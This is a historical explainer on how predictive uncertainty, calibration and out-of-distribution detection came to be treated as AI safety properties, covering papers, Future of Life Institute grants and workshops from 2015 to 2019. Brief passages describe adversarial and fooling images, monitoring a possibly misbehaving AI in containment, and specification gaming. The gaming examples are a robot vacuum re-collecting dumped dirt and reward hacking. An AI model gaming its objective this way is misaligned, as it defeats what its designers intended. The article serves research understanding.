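# Predictive uncertainty promoted as an AI safety property, 2015–2019

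## What it means for a model to know that it does not know

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about a single prediction, expressed as a number or a probability distribution, as in a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain. Between 2015 and 2019, a number of machine-learning researchers argued that it makes AI systems safer, as did some funders and some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They argued that AI systems will make mistakes, especially in situations their training did not cover, but that a system that flags unreliable predictions can stop, slow down or pass the decision to a person before a mistake does harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as systems that "know what they don't know". The technical name is uncertainty quantification, which CSET considers an open research problem.

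In this literature, saying that a model "knows" it does not know is shorthand for saying that its uncertainty score goes up when its prediction is likely to be wrong. The model does not need to have insight into itself.

The standard example comes from *What my deep model doesn't know*, a conference poster by Yarin Gal, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Zoubin Ghahramani. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned that somebody will give a model trained to recognise dog breeds a photograph of a cat. If the model runs on a website that identifies the breeds of users' dogs, none of the answers it can give will be right for the cat. If the site must answer, it should return a guess and indicate that the photograph is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary neural network returns the guess without that warning, often with a high percentage attached.

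### Where the percentage comes from

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. The dog classifier takes in the pixel values of a photograph and produces one raw score for each breed on its list. A function called softmax then turns the $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into $K$ positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

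Suppose the only labels on the list are beagle, poodle and husky, and the classifier gives a photograph scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the website reports a beagle at 94 percent. Practitioners call the largest of these numbers the classifier's confidence.

To train the network, the developers run it on many photographs whose breed they know. For each one, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the number that softmax gave to the correct breed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The resulting numbers can reasonably be read as probabilities because this penalty is a "proper scoring rule", as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). This means that on average only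 the true probabilities achieve the best possible value. But the average is over photographs like the ones in the training set, which are all of dogs, so the procedure doesn't determine what number the network should give for a cat.

Softmax makes matters worse because it uses only the differences between scores, so the scores −10, −13 and −14 also give 0.936 for beagle. If low scores mean that a picture offers little evidence for any breed, softmax discards that information. The exponential also magnifies small differences. Raising the beagle score from 5 to 7 increases the confidence from 94 to 99 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of the problem to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits, its average confidence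 was 91 percent.

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per breed. Real photographs of dogs fill only a small part of that space, so the region for beagles extends far beyond images of actual beagles. Every image falls in one of these regions, including a photograph of a cat. If coat colour and ear shape were enough to separate the three breeds in training, a cat with a beagle's colouring may fall far inside the beagle region and get a high score.

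Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this picture into a theorem. Most image classifiers of the period used ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear: the input space breaks into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor $\alpha$. From some point on, the scaled image stays inside a single region, where the score for breed $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$ for some fixed vector $v_k$ and constant $a_k$. The gap between two breeds is then

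$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

which grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax converts a growing gap into a confidence that tends to 1. The result holds for almost every starting image, provided no two breeds share the same vector in a region, so moving ever farther from the training data eventually produces near-certainty.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images. The behaviour is also not common to all classifiers. They proved that for a radial basis function network, whose scores fall with distance from stored training examples, confidence far from the data approaches $1/K$. The three-breed website would then assign about a third to each breed, which is roughly the output one would want when the photograph shows a cat.

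### Strange photographs and strange streams of photographs

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) writes the training distribution as $p_0$ and the distribution in use as $p^*$. When the two differ, the paper asks that the model still often perform well and that it can detect when it is performing badly. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything the training data covered. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining "out-of-distribution detection" for the task of identifying such inputs.

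Out-of-distribution inputs are easily confused with distribution shift. One cat among ten thousand dogs is an out-of-distribution input, though it hardly changes the overall distribution of uploads. If the developers trained the model on summer photographs, winter shifts the whole distribution towards snow and poor light, yet perhaps no single picture is very odd. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary names for the two kinds of change. Winter is a covariate shift, in which the pictures look different but the old labels still apply. The cat belongs to a semantic shift, in which a new class appears and every available label is wrong. We would like the model to label a beagle in the snow correctly, but for the cat the best we can hope for is a warning.

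Uncertainty about a prediction also has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A photograph too blurred to tell two similar breeds apart stays ambiguous however many other dog photographs the developers collect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, as with a rare breed that has only four training photographs. Kendall and Gal separated the two in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), using a network that labelled every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty rose along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty rose in visually difficult areas, and in one picture it rose where the network missed a footpath. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

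To measure epistemic uncertainty, researchers keep many plausible settings of the weights instead of one and look at how far the answers disagree. (Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two ways of getting those settings.) Write $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and $\theta$ for a setting of the weights. Then

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

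where the last term, the mutual information, measures the disagreement. Take two settings of the weights and two breeds. If both settings give 50–50, the average is 50–50 and the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. If one setting is certain of husky and the other is certain of malamute, the average is again 50–50, but now all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A single softmax output of 50–50 cannot distinguish these cases.

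The hope is that plausible settings of the weights will disagree about a cat, since the dog photographs did not determine what the network should output for it. Li and colleagues object that this gets the dependence on data backwards. As the developers add more dogs, fewer settings remain plausible and the disagreement shrinks. In the limit it vanishes, even though cats are still unfamiliar to the network. They checked this by putting a layer with uncertain weights on top of a fixed network and training it to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. With more training data, it became worse at detecting foreign images, until it did about as badly as a layer with a single setting of the weights. In a large network the disagreement may not vanish, because many settings may agree on every dog and still disagree about a cat. Even so, low epistemic uncertainty does not prove that an input is familiar.

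### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of the predictions made at 80 percent, 80 percent are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages. The usual summary, which Guo and colleagues take from earlier work, is the expected calibration error:

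$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within that bin.

Suppose the dog website makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap in that bin is $|0.7 - 0.9| = 0.2$. If these are 100 out of 1,000 predictions, and the other 900 show no gap, the expected calibration error is only $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, even though a user who relies on the 90 percent answers is wrong 30 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. When the stakes are high, Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.2 in this example.

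Calibration is different from accuracy. Temperature scaling, a method for correcting calibration, divides every raw score by one number $T$ before softmax. With $T = 2$, the scores 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in beagle drops from 94 to 74 percent. Beagle still has the highest score, so accuracy does not change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to compare how well different networks are calibrated after adjusting their general level of confidence.

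Calibration also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Developers choose $T$ using held-out photographs of dogs. If all the photographs were of cats, every answer would be wrong and perfect calibration would require zero confidence, but the highest softmax probability over three breeds is always at least a third.

### Three abilities that come apart

The safety argument depends on a model being accurate and calibrated under distribution shift, and able to flag a single unusual input. Its advocates often treated these three properties as one, which they called "knowing what it doesn't know", but a model can have any one of them without the others.

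Suppose a website classifies photographs of ten equally common dog breeds, and in winter the photographs start to contain snow. One version of the classifier still names the right breed for 90 percent of the snowy photographs, but it assigns 99.9 percent confidence to every answer, even when the photograph shows a cat. This version is accurate under distribution shift, but its confidence is too high and doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs.

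Another version gives each breed exactly 10 percent whenever a picture is dark. It is right about winter dogs one time in ten, which matches its confidence, so its calibration on them is perfect. But it is useless for identifying their breeds, and it gives a dark photograph of a cat the same 10 percent for each breed.

A third version gives every dog 99.9 percent confidence and every cat 98 percent, but gets half the winter dogs wrong. It is inaccurate and very poorly calibrated, yet a cutoff at 99 percent will still catch every cat.

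Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder form of that last case in real networks. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 92 percent on typeset letters, none of which it could label correctly. That number was meaningless as a probability, but confidence was still useful for ranking inputs. A randomly chosen digit had higher confidence than a randomly chosen letter 85 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The ranking worked better when the unfamiliar inputs were stranger. For a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, the corresponding figure was 80 percent for words from tweets but only 61 percent for words from blogs, which read more like newspapers.

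In an experiment close to the website example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on pictures of other things. Averaging over more networks made the predictions on the unfamiliar pictures less confident. This is evidence that averaging helps flag unfamiliar pictures, but it does not show whether the same networks would recognise a beagle in the snow.

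Li and colleagues think the confusion is more basic, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels applies, not whether any of them does. A photograph containing two breeds should make the classifier uncertain even if both breeds are among its labels. When they used uncertainty to separate ImageNet pictures that fit several labels from pictures that fit none, the ranking was right only about 60 percent of the time. Across 14 networks, a cutoff loose enough to accept 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of the images that fit none of the labels. They call the whole approach misspecified. That seems too strong as a verdict on every use, since they grant that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. But they are right that the approach offers no guarantee, since a network trained only to tell dogs apart need not have learned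 what distinguishes dogs from cats.

Improving one ability can even weaken the other. One way to improve flagging is to add foreign images to the training set and train the network to score all classes about equally on them. When Li and colleagues did this with a small image classifier, it got better at detecting most kinds of foreign image, but its accuracy on familiar classes under altered conditions fell by more than 10 percent. Some conflict is to be expected, because a network should ignore the snow to classify the winter beagle correctly, but it then gives no signal that the picture has changed.

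### Deep learning around 2015

These distinctions began to matter in practice because neural networks were being used outside the laboratory. Guo and colleagues write that networks were already making decisions in medical diagnosis, and they discuss a self-driving car that uses one to detect pedestrians. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune were also thinking of driverless cars when they published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* in December 2014. They started from random images and changed them step by step, keeping the changes that raised a network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, they had patterns that no person would take for a digit but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99 percent confidence. The same approach worked on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. Dogs and cats were among the hardest classes to imitate, perhaps because ImageNet has so many pictures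 of them, or perhaps because softmax divides a fixed total among so many similar breeds.

One remedy is to give the fooling images their own class and retrain the network. This did not help the digit classifier, and new images still fooled it after each of 15 rounds. Retraining worked better for the photograph classifier, where one round cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88 to 12 percent.

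Models can also make confident errors on inputs that nobody constructed to fool them, such as speech with background noise. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognition systems that developers trained on clean recordings and then ran on noisy ones. The transcriptions were very poor, but the systems often assigned them high confidence. Some of these researchers had seen this happen while training such systems.

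## Research calls, grants and workshops, 2015–2019

In January 2015, a month after Nguyen and colleagues published their fooling images, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, issued an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had drafted the letter's research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). When they published a revised version in *AI Magazine* that winter, the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures.

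The agenda contains almost nothing about a model's uncertainty in its own predictions. Researchers who won the institute's grants introduced the topic, and by the end of 2016 it had its own heading in a series of workshops.

### The 2015 priorities

Russell and colleagues divided the technical work on robustness into four problems. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't still behave badly. Security means protecting the system from intruders, and control means making sure that people can still correct it once it is running.

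Predictive uncertainty would have fitted best under validity. A verification theorem guarantees that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, the system's behaviour will satisfy requirements $\psi$. It guarantees nothing when $\varphi$ is false. For the dog website, $\varphi$ might be that every photograph shows one of the listed breeds, which a single photograph of a cat would make false. An uncertainty score that rose for the cat photograph would check $\varphi$ while the website is running.

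Russell and colleagues listed false assumptions as one way a verified system can fail, but they didn't suggest how the system might detect them. Their example was of a badly chosen requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy the requirement by dumping the same dirt and collecting it over and over.

Russell and colleagues came closer to the topic when they discussed what statistics can guarantee about learned models. The usual theorems show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, the model's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. Russell and colleagues called their settings "somewhat unrealistic", since most of the theorems assume that all examples come independently from one distribution, which rules out distributional shift. Even when that assumption holds, a meaningful guarantee takes a prohibitive amount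 of data. In the January draft, they called for stronger results, perhaps building on Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating an integral and the uncertainty of that estimate. They left that suggestion out of the *AI Magazine* version.

On control, they asked when an automated vehicle should hand over to a person, and how people and computers should divide work so that human judgement is used where it is most valuable. They didn't mention the vehicle's own uncertainty, an obvious signal for when to hand over. The uncertainty they did discuss was about the logical consequences of what a system already believes, such as the result of a calculation it hasn't carried out. They also recommended anomaly detection, but for monitoring a potentially misbehaving AI system inside a secure container.

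The institute also circulated a longer document for prospective grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. Its short-term passages on validity and control are nearly the same as those in the shorter document. The additions include software bugs that stay dormant in ordinary testing, tripwires for AI systems in confinement, and ways of detecting an intent to deceive. Both documents raise the question of how a system's learned versions of human concepts would generalise in "radically new contexts", a question about distributional shift, and both note that little work existed on it. The survey also expresses the hope that applicants would propose relevant topics it had missed.

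### The 2015 grants

Elon Musk responded to the open letter by pledging 10 million dollars. That summer the institute selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It planned to give them about 7 million dollars from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. At least four of the projects were about models that can detect when their predictions are unreliable.

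Fuxin Li, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, titled his project "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong". Kumar's *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (2016) gives the recommended funding as $121,642. The project aimed to explain why training deep networks succeeds at all, and to estimate confidence by measuring how far a new input lies from the region of image space where the trained network works well. This approach resembles the radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with distance from its training examples. Fuxin Li proposed that a robot could use the estimate to avoid dangerous manoeuvres based on wrong predictions.

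His team spent most of the first year on adversarial examples, which are images that an algorithm has altered, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies them. The team tried to detect these images. Earlier work had tried to make networks classify them correctly, but the team doubted that this would ever be safe enough, because the possible altered images far outnumber the normal ones and no training set could sample them properly. Their method ran signals from the network's early layers through a series of simple classifiers, so that an attacker would have to get past several.

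The detector could catch 90 percent of the altered images in the attacks tested, with false alarms on fewer than 10 percent of the normal ones. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood was almost enough to undo most of the attacks. Marquart (2017), in *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, also reported an accuracy above 96 percent. In the project's own summary, this figure is an "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one, not the share of images the detector gets right.

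Even a false alarm rate of 10 percent would be a serious problem for a robot. If one image in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 images include 100 attacks. The detector catches 90 of them but also flags 9,990 normal images, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

The results also fall some way short of what the project promised. Fuxin Li told Marquart that he wanted deep learning to be "increasingly self-aware", and gave the examples of a robot that mistakes a wall for an object it should fetch and a deer that jumps into the road. The team also hoped that confidence estimates could prevent accidents like the Tesla crash of May 2016, in which the car's system failed to cope with a brightly lit truck on the highway. They called the truck an adversarial example, although nobody had altered its image to deceive a network. A detector that picks up traces of one kind of tampering may well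 miss a strange but genuine scene. The team planned experiments on the Tesla scenario for the second year.

Thomas Dietterich, also at Oregon State and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a project closer to the cat problem. Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 for anomaly detection and explanation. In Dietterich's account, early AI research dealt with "known knowns" such as chess, and research since the 1980s had used probabilities to deal with "known unknowns". His project dealt with "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate at all. He wanted a system that would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the most useful of the rest, and ask people for help when it faced a situation it could not handle.

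His team began with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of one. The user picks a frequency, say 95 percent, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the right label that often. A dog that is hard to identify might get both husky and malamute, and an empty set counts as abstention. The guarantee assumes that new examples resemble the training data. When they did, the method was as accurate as promised and rarely abstained. The team then tested it on classes that were missing from the training data. As they added training data, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) became very confident that examples from the missing classes belonged to the known ones. They saw a similar effect in a deep network trained on small photographs and tested on images from the computer game NetHack. Li, Lu and colleagues later described this problem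 in 2025.

Dietterich therefore favoured a separate anomaly score. The isolation forest performed best in the team's comparisons. It splits the data at random until each point is alone and treats points that need few splits as anomalies. Developers still have to choose the score that raises an alarm. They can't find this threshold by testing on every kind of unfamiliar object, which Dietterich calls "aliens", because they don't know what the aliens will be.

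The team found a way around this, which they presented at ICML in 2018. It requires a large unlabelled sample from the real world, such as recordings from cars on highways, and an estimate $\alpha$ of the fraction of aliens in it. Write $F(t)$ for the share of objects that score at or below a threshold $t$. The sample is a mixture of known objects and aliens, so subtracting the known part leaves the aliens:

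$$F_{\text{alien}}(t) = \frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{known}}(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 10 percent of the sample are aliens, and 86.5 percent of the sample and 96 percent of the known objects score at or below some threshold. Then the share of aliens at or below it is $F_{\text{alien}} = (0.865 - 0.9 \times 0.96)/0.1 = 0.01$. An alarm for scores above that threshold would catch 99 percent of the aliens and also go off for 4 percent of the known objects. If $\alpha$, the estimated share of aliens, is too high, the formula overstates the share of aliens missed, as long as known objects tend to have lower scores. The developers then choose a stricter threshold than they need, so the team's guarantee still holds.

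This guarantee was an advance on an unsupported confidence score, but it is sensitive to small measurement errors. In the example, if the measured share of the sample were 86.6 percent instead of 86.5, the estimated share of missed aliens would double. This sensitivity increases as aliens become rarer, so developers would need very large samples. The guarantee also applies only to aliens like those in the sample, and it does not determine what a car should do when the alarm goes off. Dietterich suggested that the car could slow down and pull over, but he pointed out that braking may also be dangerous if the unfamiliar thing is snow covering an icy road.

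The abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* include two more projects on the theme. Percy Liang of Stanford wanted to train models that would do well under any distribution within a "safe" family. He also wanted to test whether a model's assumptions still held while it was running, and trigger a fallback if they didn't. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago noted that "I don't know" is often a safe and appropriate answer. He proposed choosing the predictions that do best in the worst case consistent with past data.

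Ziebart's approach produces caution because the model minimizes its worst-case penalty. Suppose there are two breeds and no relevant training data, and the model gives beagle a probability of $q$. In the worst case, the true breed is the one with the lower probability, and the penalty is $-\log \min(q, 1-q)$. This is smallest at $q = 1/2$, so the model gives even odds. With relevant data there are fewer possible worst cases, and the model can give one breed a higher probability. The abstract describes planned analysis and experiments but doesn't show that the method would work on photographs, where it is hard to define which training examples are relevant.

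This was a minor part of the programme. Fuxin Li and Dietterich together received less than 5 percent of the money, far less than a single centre for strategic research on AI received.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Some of the same people then organised three workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the two main machine-learning conferences, ICML and NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018). The lead organiser was Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had a grant from the institute for an unrelated summer school. Steinhardt (2016) posted the first call for papers, *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, in April and *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* in September. Weller (2017) sent out the final call for the third workshop, *CfP: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML 2017*.

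| | ICML, New York, June 2016 | NIPS, Barcelona, December 2016 | ICML, Sydney, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Adrian Weller | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Liang | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Smitha Milli, Weller |
| Sponsors in the call | None | Open Philanthropy Project, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | None |
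| Main themes | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |

"Awareness", the theme closest to predictive uncertainty, does not appear in the April call, although the organisers did ask under robustness how to "identify bad inputs and take appropriately conservative actions". By September they had moved that question under the new heading and added others. They asked how a system could signal that it was "no longer able to make reliable predictions or decisions", and how it could detect that it needed retraining or was poorly calibrated. The 2017 call repeats this passage word for word.

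The organisers did not explain the change in any of the calls. In June, between the first two calls, Steinhardt and his co-authors had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which they said a model should detect when it is performing badly. That paper may well have been the reason. The September call suggests another possible reason. In April the organisers had asked how people could meaningfully monitor large systems and intervene when problems arose, but in September they opened by asking how to deploy systems safely on a scale where human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible". A system that signals its own failures could show people where to look when they cannot watch everything.

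Value learning also became a theme in September. In April, a question under adaptation had mentioned uncertainty about the "loss function", the quantity a system tries to minimise. The September call included a question about how a system should act when it is uncertain about its values. The organisers now put objective uncertainty, a system's uncertainty about what it should aim at, under a different heading from uncertainty about predictions. The official abstract, NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, keeps the awareness theme but omits value learning. The next year, Weller's call included questions about value alignment and about reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designer did not intend, but ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* mentions neither. Weller's call also included a question about what happens to a system's guarantees if its users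 are "suboptimal or even adversarial", which matters for any plan to have the system defer to them.

The word "safety" also appears intermittently. The April call doesn't use it, but borrows the phrase "robust and beneficial" from the institute's agenda. The September call refers to "guaranteeing the safety" of self-driving cars and surgical assistants. In 2017 the organisers again wrote only about reliability. The sponsors did write about safety. CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk, described the 29 papers at the NIPS workshop as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and said such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". Machine-learning researchers perhaps found "reliability" easier to accept, and much of the work would have been the same under either name.

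The heading did not guarantee that anyone would work on the problem. Dietterich's account of the first workshop, which Kumar includes among the results of his grant, lists discussions of causal effects, adversarial attacks, risk-sensitive training and formal guarantees for a system's behaviour. He thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions, but none of them is about a model's estimate of its own reliability. At NIPS, the programme included Zinkevich's *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016), an invited talk, and a panel called *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

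### Other workshops

Researchers working on uncertainty in neural networks held a separate workshop. According to the NIPS (2016) workshop programme, Gal, Christos Louizos, Ghahramani, Kevin Murphy and Max Welling held a workshop on Bayesian deep learning the day after Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and the two workshops had no organiser in common. Researchers in health and transport, where the case for uncertainty estimates seemed strongest, had their own workshops on the same day as the reliability workshop.

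At ICML 2017, the topic was again spread across several workshops. The organisers of a workshop on autonomous vehicles listed "uncertainty propagation in deep neural networks" near the end of their topics. In a talk there, Amar Shah of the University of Cambridge argued that model uncertainty was as important as accuracy and that the field was overlooking it. The next day, two workshops relevant to how a model could decline to answer, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and Picky Learners, ran at the same time. The organisers of Picky Learners wanted papers on conformal prediction and on learning with rejection, in which a model may abstain.

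The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence held a workshop on uncertainty in deep learning in 2018, and ICML held one on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning in 2019. Dietterich, Hendrycks and Lakshminarayanan helped to organise the ICML workshop. They called well-calibrated uncertainty "indispensable" for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards, so the topic now had support from the industry that was building the models. The named sponsors of the 2016 reliability workshop had been a philanthropic funder and two academic centres.

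"Safety" was meanwhile appearing in workshop titles. In 2019 there were workshops on safe AI for automated driving at the computer-vision conference CVPR, on safe machine learning at the deep-learning conference ICLR, and on safety and robustness in decision making at NeurIPS. But predictive uncertainty was not a category in the Future of Life Institute's published breakdown of the 35 papers at the ICLR workshop, though a paper or two may have come under "other robustness". Fourteen papers were about adversarial examples, five were about long-term safety and value alignment, and the rest were on interpretability, safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. Half of the submissions on near-term safety had been about adversarial examples, so the selection partly reflects what researchers submitted. A panel on research priorities at the same workshop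 recommended more work on realistic attacks, richer environments for testing value alignment, fairness and cybersecurity.

The ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness ran again in 2020 and 2021, and NeurIPS still hosted the Bayesian deep learning workshop in 2021.

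## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016: detecting bad performance and responding to it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out three months before the organisers of the second reliability workshop added "awareness" to their themes in September 2016. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to show that researchers could already study accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The last of the paper's five problems, distributional shift (section 7), differs from most of the others because the designer has given the system the right goal. The system would behave well if its beliefs were correct, but its training has left it with wrong ones.

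*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot learned its job on a factory floor, it might use chemicals too harsh for an office, and if it has never encountered a pet, it might try to wash one with soap. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, called all five problems minor for current systems but important for future ones.

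### The fear of silent failure

Amodei and colleagues wanted models both to perform well on new data and to detect when they were performing badly. They wrote that a model that detects a problem should ideally act cautiously or ask a person for help. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a summary posted with the paper, OpenAI asked whether systems that are not robust could "at least fail gracefully", and gave the example of an image classifier that indicates uncertainty about new kinds of images.

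The authors worried most about failures that nobody notices. The overconfident speech recognisers they had trained were a mild case. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the scan for a doctor to inspect. A system controlling a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region was short of power, and overload the grid by sending more. Learned safety checks can fail in the same way. If a robot relies on its vision system to confirm that a route is clear, a scene unlike the training data may make the check fail just when the robot needs it.

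In an interview published as Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei gave another example, a Google photo app that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He thought the app should have recognised that the pictures were unlike its training data and been very careful about which class to assign. A warning would have been better than the insult, but the best remedy was for the app to perform well, the first half of the goal. The correct label, "person", was available, and Amodei himself attributed the error partly to training data made up largely of white faces.

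### Reweighting the training data

Developers usually have plenty of labelled data from training and little or none from use, so they can't simply count a deployed model's mistakes. Importance weighting is one way around this. It relies on the covariate-shift assumption, $p_0(y\mid x)=p^*(y\mid x)$, which means that the mix of inputs $x$ may change but the chance of each correct answer $y$ for a given input does not. The developers take the penalty $L$ on each labelled example and multiply it by how much more common such inputs have become:

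$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,L(x,y)\right]$$

Suppose 90 percent of a speech recogniser's training recordings are clean and 10 percent are noisy, and it gets 5 percent of clean recordings and 40 percent of noisy ones wrong. Its expected error on data with this mix is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 40 = 8.5$ percent. In use, half the recordings are noisy. To match the new mix, the developers weight clean recordings by $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and noisy ones by $0.5/0.1 = 5$, which raises the expected error to 22.5 percent. They can calculate this without labelling any new recordings, and they could use the same weights to retrain the model.

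The estimate now depends heavily on a small number of noisy recordings. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is an example's weight. For 1,000 recordings in the original proportions, it is about 360. If only 1 percent of the training data had been noisy, it would have been about 40, and with no noisy recordings there would have been nothing to reweight. Amodei and colleagues point out that the variance of the estimate is very large or infinite unless the two distributions are close. Importance weighting is therefore least reliable for the unfamiliar inputs that worried them most.

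"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raises a more basic objection to the covariate-shift assumption, which is that nobody can test it, because it concerns how inputs relate to correct answers and unlabelled data contain only inputs. Suppose a classifier calls a patient ill whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the training data, half the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. The classifier is wrong 15 percent of the time, and 55 percent of scans show a shadow. At a new hospital, only 27 percent do. If covariate shift holds, patients with a shadow are as likely to be ill as before, as are patients without one, and the error falls to 13 percent. If label shift holds instead, fewer patients are ill, but shadows are as common as before among ill patients and among healthy ones. Then 10 percent of the patients are ill, and the error rises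 to 19 percent. The unlabelled scans would look the same in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues later proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine how the new inputs relate to their labels. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift.

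Some assumptions are easier to refute than others. Under label shift, for example, the share of scans with a shadow must lie between 20 and 90 percent, so a hospital where 95 percent showed one would disprove the assumption. Amodei and colleagues made this point about assumptions that require a model of how the inputs arise, but warned that methods built on such models can do very badly when the model is wrong.

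### Assuming less about the data

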